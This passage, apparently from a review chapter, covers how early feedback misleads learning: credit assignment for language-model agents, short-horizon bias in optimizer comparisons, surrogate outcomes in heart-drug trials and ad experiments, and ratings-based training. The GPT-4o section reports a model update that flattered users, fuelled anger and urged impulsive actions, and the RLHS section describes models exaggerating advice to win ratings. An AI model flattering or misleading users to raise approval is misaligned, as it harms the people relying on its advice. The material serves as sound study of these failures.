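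The experiment isolated the effect of missing information. Agents with and without the flow map had the same task and rewards, but only those without it failed to increase drag. The map seems to have helped in much the same way as the row of lights in the Mars game, by showing the state of a system whose rewards were otherwise hard to interpret.

But some of the early feedback was also the opposite of the later result. In 94 per cent of the 4,918 episodes that Terpin and D'Andrea analysed, drag fell noticeably in the first few seconds. It also fell first in 96 per cent of the 1,092 episodes that later had a sustained increase. An agent trained to increase drag therefore usually got a bad result before a good one, while an agent trained to reduce it got a good result immediately. This could explain why lacking a flow map did so much more harm in the first task.

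The early fall in drag can't fully explain the difficulty, because agents with the map faced it too and succeeded. The fall was also often small. The researchers counted any fall of at least about 1 per cent of normal drag, and by that measure drag fell first in 96 per cent of successful episodes. With a threshold roughly five times as high, the share was 42 per cent. Terpin and D'Andrea conclude that the fall may have contributed to the difficulty, but that their data don't prove it was the only cause.

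### Language-model agents with one score at the end

AI agents based on language models now do tasks that take many steps, such as searching the web and writing software. Developers often train them with a single score at the end of each task, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *TRCA* (2026) notes that such a score can't reliably show how much each action contributed.

A common way to train an agent is to have it attempt the same task several times and compare each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, every action in a successful attempt then gets a credit of +0.75, and every action in a failed one gets −0.25. If an agent takes 49 good steps and then makes one fatal mistake, training discourages all 50 equally. *VICT* (2026) identifies spreading one score over every action as a reason such training is inefficient. If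 all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the agent learns nothing. When the agent solves a task only once in 100 attempts, this happens in about 92 per cent of groups.

One remedy is to compare actions instead of whole attempts. Some methods find states that several attempts reached and compare what the agent did next. Others restart an attempt partway through and try several continuations. If four of five continuations succeed after one action and only one of five after another, the developer has direct evidence about the two actions. Running the extra continuations takes more computing time, and comparing existing attempts works only if they reach the same state or similar enough ones.

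Other methods use the outcome to judge earlier steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model do this after each attempt. *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids this extra work in tasks where actions have predictable effects by comparing the agent's chance of success before and after each action. An action that raises this chance from 20 to 60 per cent gets credit for tripling it, even if the agent later fails for another reason. RUDDER had used a similar idea, but with the difference between two predictions instead of their ratio.

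In *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent working on a long task must periodically summarise its progress and cite the steps it considers most important. Training compares the cited steps across successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives them more weight. The comparison matters because an agent that failed may have been wrong about which steps were useful. The method did better than the strongest existing ones on difficult search and research tasks.

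*VICT* uses the final check as evidence, and that check often has several parts. If a travel-booking task requires the right date and a price below a set limit, an action that demonstrably set the date can get credit for that part. The method gives extra credit only when it can find such a link, so it will miss useful actions that left no trace, such as ruling out a bad hotel.

None of these methods helps much if the agent never succeeds at any part of a task, as happened with the two small models in *Environments as Scaffold*. A reverse curriculum, named in the full title of *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), is one way around this problem. The agent starts near the end of a task that someone has already solved, and its starting point moves back as it improves. In the 20-state chain, an agent that began at the last state would get the reward at once. Each earlier starting point would then be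 one step from a state whose value it had already learned. But developers need at least one successful example and a way to start the agent partway through it.

These methods are hard to rank because their developers tested them on different tasks and models. They also all take the final score as given. If a programming agent gets a score of 1 whenever its code passes today's tests, better credit assignment will help it learn to pass them, but gives it no information about whether the code will be easy to maintain next year. The same applies to an agent trained on approval that users give before they know how its advice turned out.

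## Comparisons of machine-learning training runs

Researchers who develop AI models also have to learn from incomplete results. A full-sized training run costs so much that they usually compare methods on small models or in short runs, then use the best method for the full-sized run. The cheaper runs are their learning setting and the full-sized run is their target setting, so they can pick the wrong method for the same reasons as the agents they train.

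Training changes a model's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and a decay schedule lowers it as training goes on. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

### Short-horizon bias

In the 2010s, several research groups wrote programs that chose the learning rate automatically. Such a program might have to repeat the training thousands of times, so each trial could last only about a hundred steps, while real training takes many thousands. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that these short trials favour learning rates far too low for a long run, a problem they named short-horizon bias.

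They explained it with a simple model called the noisy quadratic problem. The loss is like height in a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the lowest point. The program estimates the slope from a small random batch of data, so each step goes partly in the wrong direction. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the steep sides, which adds to the loss, but they also move quickly along the floor. A lower learning rate reduces the bouncing almost at once, but it slows movement along the floor for the rest of the run.

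A version with two directions shows how large the effect can be. In each direction, a step at learning rate α changes the distance θ from the lowest point to

θ − α*h*(θ − *c*),

where *h* is the curvature and *c* is random noise. Let the steep direction have a curvature of 1 and noise with a variance of 1. After a while, the bouncing adds α/(2(2 − α)) to the loss, which is 0.17 at a learning rate of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.05. Let the flat direction have a curvature of 0.002 and no noise, and let it contribute 1 to the loss at the start. Each step multiplies that part by (1 − 0.002α)².

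Two runs start from the same point, after a period at a learning rate of 0.5. One cuts the rate to 0.05 at once and the other doesn't:

| Further steps | Loss after cutting at once | Loss after staying at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

A researcher who compared the runs at any point in the first 90 steps would choose to cut the learning rate. If the second run's rate is also cut to 0.05, but only for the last 100 steps, its final loss is 0.17, about a fifth of the loss of the run with the immediate cut.

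The bias needs both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, the bouncing dies out even at the high learning rate, so cutting the rate early has no benefit. If curvature and noise are the same in every direction, there is no flat direction to neglect, and the current loss summarizes everything that matters for the rest of the run. Wu and colleagues proved that in this case, for the basic training method, the learning rate that is best for the next step is also best for the long run. When curvature is uneven, two runs can have the same loss even though one is much further along the valley floor. You then can't tell the state of the run from its loss, much as players couldn't tell the state of the Mars game from its identical buttons.

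Wu and colleagues also tested a problem with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A greedy schedule, which chose the best learning rate for each next step, ended with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best constant rate. A schedule optimised for the final step ended at 4.25. It kept the rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

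Real neural networks had the same problem. Wu and colleagues chose learning-rate decay schedules for a small image-recognition network by its loss after 100 steps. After 20,000 steps, its training loss was over a thousand times higher than with a schedule chosen for 20,000 steps, though the gap in recognition errors was smaller. They also tried to remove the noise by using the same batch of data throughout each short trial, but the program then set learning rates so high that training became unstable.

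A more promising remedy is to change when to measure the loss. In the noisy quadratic problem, Wu and colleagues added 50 steps of decay to the end of each trial before comparing the losses. This favoured higher learning rates, because the decay had removed the bouncing and left mainly the progress along the floor.

### Eleven optimizers judged at the end of training

The same difficulty affects the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns the estimated slope into a change in the parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Developers of newer optimizers have often reported that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast, yet few large models have been trained with them.

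In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives. They trained language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a common guideline of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They measured each alternative's speed by working out how much data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to match an alternative trained on 10 billion, the alternative is 1.4 times as fast.

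Wen and colleagues first found that many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which was as large as most of the gains developers had claimed for new optimizers. They therefore tuned each optimizer separately, varying one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopping when no change did. After this tuning, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

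Rankings also changed during training. The loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times while the learning rate decayed, so the optimizer that was ahead partway through could finish behind. A possible reason, based on the noisy quadratic problem, is that the loss before the decay includes both bouncing and lack of progress, and optimizers may differ in how much of each they have. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from halfway through a long run is also a poor substitute for a short run, because the learning rate has not yet come down.

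The best optimizer also depended on how long training lasted. Muon was best with one to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. All three are matrix-based, meaning they adjust whole tables of parameters together, whereas AdamW scales each parameter separately. The matrix-based optimizers consistently beat the others on models with up to 520 million parameters.

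The advantage of matrix-based optimizers shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times the speed of AdamW at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A 1.1-times speedup saves about 9 per cent of the data, but matrix-based optimizers also need up to 10 per cent more computing per step, even in a good implementation, which could use up most of that saving. On ten standard tests, the largest model averaged 67.0 per cent when trained with Muon and 67.2 per cent with AdamW. Wen and colleagues extended the trend to 7 billion parameters and projected that Muon would perform slightly worse than AdamW.

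This last prediction is uncertain because it rests on 16 runs with much smaller models. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues also extrapolated the optimizers' settings from smaller models, and checked them with a full search only for AdamW. Less exact tuning of Muon could explain part of its decline. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) cites a larger-scale study with very large batches in which both Muon and Soap still beat AdamW. Xu concludes that matrix-based methods have a real advantage, but that its size depends heavily on how researchers test them.

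### A ranking that barely moved

Small runs can also be a good guide. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models to compare a similar list of optimizers. The ranking hardly changed when they went from 124 million to 210 million parameters, and almost all the best settings carried over. The main exceptions were Lion and Signum, which needed a lower learning rate on the larger model. Doubling the length of the longest runs on the smaller model didn't change the ranking either, once they had retuned each optimizer for long training.

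This was an easy test, because the larger model had only 1.7 times as many parameters and the researchers kept the batch size and the amounts of data the same. Other changes did alter the ranking. With small batches, a version of the optimizer Muon led after 1 billion tokens, but AdEMAMix led in longer runs. Larger batches helped Lion, Signum and MARS. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS were clearly the best, while Lion and Signum did poorly despite the large batches. Soap beat AdamW in runs up to the Chinchilla length, but AdamW overtook it in longer ones.

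The two benchmarks produced different rankings of the best optimizers. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did better than Muon, and Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, because they used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000. MARS averages out noise in the slope estimates, which helps most when batches are small and the estimates are noisier. But Semenov and colleagues still found MARS ahead at 720 million parameters with batches of 1 million tokens, so batch size can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues point out that Semenov and colleagues tested lower learning rates at that model size and didn't tune Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the model.

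Both rankings may be correct. A university group with a few processors may train with small batches, and a company with thousands of processors will use large ones, so each needs results from runs at the batch size it uses.

### Better scores before fine-tuning, worse models after

Even the final result of a training run can be early feedback. Developers usually fine-tune a language model before anyone uses it, so its loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, matters mainly as a sign of how good the fine-tuned model will be.

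Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested whether lowering the learning rate during pretraining improves the model after fine-tuning, in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters under several learning rate schedules. One schedule raised the rate over a short period at the start and then kept it constant. The others lowered it to a tenth of its maximum or to zero, either gradually or only near the end. They then fine-tuned every model on the same examples and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each.

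They repeated the comparison with an extra stage of training on selected data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and with 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, about 100 times the Chinchilla amount for the smaller model. The table compares the constant learning rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure. Positive differences are bad for loss and good for test scores.

| Training | Loss before fine-tuning | Test scores before | Test scores after |
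|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, extra stage | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, extra stage | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, extra stage | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the constant rate did worse than the best decaying schedule before fine-tuning and better than every decaying schedule afterwards. The gains are small, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be luck, but the same result in all six comparisons is unlikely to be. The reversal is clearest for the loss. On the test scores before fine-tuning, the constant rate ranked third of seven schedules in the basic comparison with 8 billion parameters and fifth of seven with 1 billion, so these scores were an unreliable guide to later performance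 but did not consistently reverse the ranking.

Yano and colleagues think decay leaves a model in a sharper part of the valley, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss more. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it would do more damage there. By their measure, models trained with decaying schedules ended up in places two to three times as sharp. Among the models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation between sharpness and test scores after fine-tuning was −0.71. With only seven schedules, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

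In the problem that Wu and colleagues described, decaying the learning rate did harm because it came too early, and a late cut gave the best final result. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, even a late cut made the model worse for the next stage of training. A developer who isn't sure whether others will fine-tune a model can keep the rate constant for most of the run, save a copy, and then lower the rate. The decayed version will probably do better without further training, and the saved copy will probably be the better starting point for fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on example answers, so their results don't show whether a decayed model is also a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

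### Separating a method's ceiling from its speed

Reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing time for language models, and researchers have less experience predicting its results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor) to study this. They trained models on mathematics problems and regularly measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training.

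They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each run. After an amount of computing *C*, the pass rate is

*R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the run approaches. *M* is the amount of computing needed to reach half of the eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. A method with a low *M* looks good early, but the method with the highest *A* will reach the highest pass rate if training lasts long enough.

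Batch size and answer length both changed places in this way. Khatri and colleagues' standard recipe used batches of 768 answers, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. They tried a larger batch and a longer limit separately:

| Run | Half of gain reached (*M*) | Ceiling (*A*) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 GPU-hours | 0.610 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Answers up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |

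By these fits, the standard run has made 79 per cent of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run has made 21 per cent. If both started with a pass rate of 0.3, the large-batch run would take the lead after roughly 38,000 GPU-hours. A researcher with a budget of 5,000 or even 20,000 GPU-hours would see the standard run clearly ahead.

Improvements don't always start slowly. A larger model had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller one with only a sixth of the computing. Many other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, mainly changed how quickly training approached the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues removed the parts of their recipe one at a time, most versions ended with ceilings within 0.02 of each other. Among methods with such similar ceilings, none will end up far above an early leader.

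The early fits predicted the large runs well. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues' fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The run stayed close to the fitted curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours, and a new fit to all the data gave 0.655. For the larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of the standard recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. The 0.035 advantage for large batches is only a little bigger than that.

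The forecast depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74, still well above the actual result. A researcher with only the early data would need some other reason to prefer the sigmoid, such as its success on previous runs.

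These predictions also extended only two or three times as far as the data. By 50,000 hours, the large-batch run was well past the midpoint of its curve. A fit at 5,000 hours would have required estimating the ceiling of a curve that had hardly begun to bend, and the earlier example of crossing curves showed that such estimates are unreliable. The method also assumes that training stays stable. One popular recipe began to break down after about 6,000 hours, when too many answers exceeded the length limit, and a smooth curve fitted before then could not have predicted this.

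### When to discard early losers

Successive halving is a common way to save computing when there are many candidates. It works in rounds:

1. Start all the candidates with the same small budget, such as 16 runs of one hour each.
2. Rank them by their current scores and stop the worse half.
3. Continue the survivors until each has had twice as much training as before.
4. Repeat the ranking and stopping until one run is left.

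With 16 candidates, all train for one hour, then the best eight continue to two hours, the best four to four hours, the best two to eight hours and the best one to 16 hours. The total is 48 training hours, compared with 256 for training all 16 to the end. The saving comes from stopping runs based on their early rankings. A run stopped by mistake is never resumed, so the error is not corrected, as in the hot stove effect.

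The method keeps the eventual winner as long as it is in the better half at every cut, so it is safer than picking the leader of a short trial. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, Muon was ahead of Soap and Kron at the Chinchilla amount of data, but a first cut there would have kept both because they already beat AdamW and similar optimizers. A second or third cut at the same point could have removed them.

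It is safe to stop a run that trails the leader by more than it can still gain, provided that the leader won't get worse. Researchers can get an upper limit on the remaining gain from similar completed runs or, if the curve has clearly begun to level off, from a ceiling fitted to it. Stopping is also reasonable when the candidates differ only in speed, or when earlier complete runs show that the ranking at this stage usually lasts. It is risky when candidates differ in batch size, answer length or learning-rate schedule, because changing any of these can worsen early results but improve later ones. Random variation adds to the risk, so a gap smaller than the usual difference between repeated runs is not a reason to stop.

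In the earlier example, the slow learner has a ceiling of 0.9 and the fast learner has a ceiling of 0.6. Any cut before their curves cross at about *t* = 55 would discard the slow learner, which would have finished 0.3 ahead. The rule about remaining gains would prevent this mistake, because at *t* = 15 the slow learner trails by 0.24 but can still gain 0.67.

A researcher who doesn't know when the curves cross can use Hyperband, a method that runs successive halving several times with different starting budgets. Some of these searches make their first cut late, when the rankings are more reliable, but test fewer candidates.

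### A protocol for fair comparison

These papers support most of the following steps, and the last one is an addition that follows from the risk of stopping runs early.

1. **Describe the target run first.** Researchers should write down its model size, amount of data and batch size, and what they want to save. Xu notes that an optimizer can win on data and lose on computing time or memory.
2. **Tune every method separately, with the same effort.** In Wen and colleagues' tests, Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Giving both the same value would have handicapped one of them. Xu adds that researchers should report how much computing they spent on tuning each method.
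3. **Compare finished runs.** Each run should complete its own decay schedule. To compare methods at three budgets, researchers should complete a run for each budget instead of taking three checkpoints from one long run.
4. **Vary model size and data separately.** Xu recommends at least two model sizes that differ by a factor of four or more, each with a short and a long run. The step from 124 million to 210 million parameters falls well short of that.
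5. **Measure the noise.** A few repeats of one method show how large a difference has to be before it means anything.
6. **Test predictions before relying on them.** Researchers can fit a curve to the first half of a run and check it against the second half, as Khatri and colleagues did. They should choose the shape of the curve before they see the second half.
7. **Measure the model after the last stage of training.** If users will get a fine-tuned model, researchers should fine-tune every candidate and compare the results.
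8. **Let a few losers finish.** When researchers stop runs early, they can choose some of the stopped runs at random and train them to the end. If any of these overtake the winner, the cuts came too early.

Few groups can afford all of this. Semenov and colleagues spent about 30,000 GPU-hours on models with at most 720 million parameters, and still tuned most settings on short runs and reused them for long ones. A group with less money should probably test fewer methods but still tune them well and finish the runs, because a badly tuned rival or an unfinished schedule can make the wrong method look best, however many methods the group compares.

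## Trials of medicines and digital products that measured both early and late outcomes

A researcher who chooses the wrong training method can train another model, but a hospital or company that acts on a misleading early result may affect millions of people before it discovers the mistake. Waiting also has drawbacks, since a drug may change a blood test within weeks but take years to show an effect on survival. Institutions therefore often rely on a surrogate outcome, an early measure used in place of one that is slow or expensive to observe. They can check a surrogate by continuing a randomised trial until they know the late outcome.

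### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Most patients barely notice them, but those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the mid-1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that this would save lives. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had linked one of these drugs, flecainide, to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in patients with heart disease.

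The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and recorded the heartbeat with a portable monitor. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients continued to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

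Everyone in the comparison had therefore already had a good early result on one of the drugs. The table shows what happened over the next ten months, on average, to those assigned to encainide, flecainide or the matching placebo:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

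Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

A doctor outside the trial would probably not have noticed the harm. Among 30 such patients, the drugs would have raised the expected number of deaths over ten months from one to about two. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly without the drugs, and the doctor would have had no placebo group for comparison. But for three patients out of four, the doctor would have seen prompt, clear evidence of success on the heart monitor.

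The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers changed the entry rules to select patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. This second trial also ended early because more patients on the drug than off it died or had cardiac arrests.

Doctors may then have applied the lesson too widely. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. Most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had had procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. The trial was good evidence about similar patients, but the learning setting again differs from the target setting for someone with a different heart condition and modern treatment,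 in whom the drug's effect could be better or worse.

### How a good surrogate can point the wrong way

The heart drugs are an example of the surrogate paradox, since they improved the early measure and harmed the patients. In the simplest version of the paradox, a treatment's effect has two parts:

total effect = (change in surrogate × benefit per unit) + effect by other routes.

Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 2 units and each unit adds 0.5 to a patient's health, but the treatment also separately reduces health by 1.5. The total effect on health is 2 × 0.5 − 1.5, or −0.5.

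This surrogate would pass most ordinary checks, because patients with higher values are healthier, with or without the treatment, and raising the value improves their health. But the treatment helps overall only if the separate harm is smaller than 1, and the surrogate doesn't measure that harm. If the harm were 0.6, the treatment would still help, though less than half as much as predicted from the surrogate. If a doctor raised the dose because of the encouraging early result, and this doubled both the benefit and the harm, the surrogate would improve by 4 but the total effect would be −1, twice the net harm of the original dose.

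The paradox can also occur without a separate harm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unobserved factor may influence both the early and the late outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time click on more articles and keep using a news site for longer, so clicks and loyalty are positively correlated. But suppose each extra click on a misleading headline annoys the reader and reduces loyalty by 0.25. A change that adds 2 such clicks then lowers loyalty by 0.5, even though readers who click more still tend to be more loyal.

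A treatment can also raise the average value of a surrogate while lowering average health. Suppose it raises the surrogate by 3 in 80 per cent of patients, whose health doesn't depend on the surrogate, and lowers it by 2 in the other 20 per cent, who lose one unit of health for each unit the surrogate falls. The average surrogate rises by 2, while average health falls by 0.4.

The heart trial doesn't establish which version applied. The extra beats may have been partly a cause of sudden death and partly a sign of a scarred heart, in which case suppressing them would have helped less than doctors expected. The excess deaths from arrhythmia suggest that the drugs also did direct harm.

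### Advertisements that users learn to ignore

A search engine that shows more ads usually earns more immediately. But if the ads are poor, users gradually learn to ignore them, which lowers income from later searches. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness", and they use "ads sightedness" for the opposite effect, when better ads make users more willing to click.

The learned effect is hard to measure even with a longer test. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the direct effect of a new system varies with the season and with other changes to the site. These variations can be larger than the learned effect, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

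The researchers solved the problem with two experimental designs. In the simpler design, one group of users sees the new advertisements for several months while another sees the old ones. Both groups then see the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from what users learned earlier, because nothing else separates the groups. The disadvantage is that the researchers have no answer until the treatment period ends.

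The other design allows a comparison every day. One group of browsers, identified by cookies (small files that websites store on a device), gets the new advertisements throughout. Each day the researchers draw a new random group from browsers that normally see the old advertisements and show it the new ones for that day only. Seasonal changes affect both groups because they see the same advertisements on the same day, so the groups differ only in what they have seen before.

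Suppose a new layout raises clicks by 10 per cent among people who haven't seen it before, but constant exposure to it reduces users' willingness to click by 15(1 − e^(−*t*/60)) per cent after *t* days.

| Day | Clicks from newly exposed users | Clicks from constantly exposed users | Learned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +10% | +6.6% | −3.1% |
| 56 | +10% | 0% | −9.1% |
| 90 | +10% | −2.8% | −11.7% |
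| Eventually | +10% | −6.5% | −15% |

The middle two columns compare clicks with those under the old layout. A two-week test would favour the new layout, but the company would lose clicks from about the eighth week. The daily comparison would reveal the learned change while it was still small, which could give the company time to fit a curve and estimate the change's final size.

Hohnhold and colleagues' *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports curves of roughly this shape in ten experiments on the number and ranking of advertisements. Users' willingness to click approached a new level in each group, and the same rate of learning fitted all ten experiments fairly well. Whether willingness rose or fell depended on the quality of the advertisements, which the researchers measured by their relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to.

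Google responded to these results in 2011 by giving users' satisfaction after a click more weight in the auction that decides which advertisements appear. The results also led it to cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, which could bias the results, but Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would not explain why the quality of advertisements predicted the learned change so well. The small number of studies is a more serious limit. Each study typically took about three months, so the researchers had very little data for a model that predicts long-run effects from short tests. They also found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changes in advertising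 quality.

The result may also depend on the product. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a program that altered the advertisements they saw. Hiding 82 per cent of the advertisements raised time on the site by only 6 per cent, so a site like Facebook has much less reason than Google to show fewer. Replacing targeted advertisements with untargeted ones sharply reduced clicks and long-run use, which agrees with Google's finding that quality matters.

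### How often early results reverse

Early tests may mislead less often than famous reversals suggest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects often change size between the short and the long run but rarely change sign. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

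The participants said reversals are more common with changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some price tests. A game can raise income by pressing players to pay, then lose it when those players leave. Price tests can mislead for products such as holiday stays, where the best price depends on how many days remain before the stay.

Sigerson and colleagues give several examples that involve quality:

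| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time after a year |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |

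Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often. A company that counted searches might have taken the extra effort as a sign that users liked the results more.

The early effects in the table are small, and a typical test of one or two weeks would have favoured the wrong choice in all three cases. If a company makes many such choices in the same direction, the losses add up, even though each test accurately measures the effect during the test period.

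Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that reversals are rare is weak. Few companies run long experiments, and few publish systematic records of them. Teams also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, much as AI researchers stop weak training runs, so the tests that continue are not a random sample. Publication probably biases the record in the opposite direction, toward reversals, because a surprising reversal is more interesting to report than an effect that stayed the same. The workshop's experts have seen many unpublished tests, which makes their opinion more useful than a count of published cases but hard for anyone else to check.

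Misjudging the size of an effect can matter as much as misjudging its direction. In an experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of more advertising could be over twice as large after a year as after two months. A change that raises income by 3 per cent and loses 2 per cent of listeners at two months may look worthwhile then, but much worse once the loss has reached 4 per cent.

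### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable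 answers.

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

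In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it also promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials looked good.

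This case is a less clear example of a reversal over time than the heart trial, because OpenAI reported no long-run outcome for users of the two versions and discovered the problem within days. The model might also have passed a longer user trial with the same ratings, since they favoured agreement, so the company needed a different measure as well as a later one. Universities have a similar problem when they judge teachers by student ratings, which can favour teachers who make a course pleasant over those who help students do well in later courses.

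### Ratings given after the consequences

Raters could judge advice better if they knew the results of following it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea in *RLHS*. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an answer when they read it. Their rating of advice therefore depends on how well they expect it to work, and the model can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

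Liang and colleagues instead add a simulation between the advice and the rating. A simulated customer decides what to do, a language model simulates the result, and the rater judges the advice only after that. Raising false hopes does not improve the advising model's rating, because its words no longer determine what the rater believes about the outcome.

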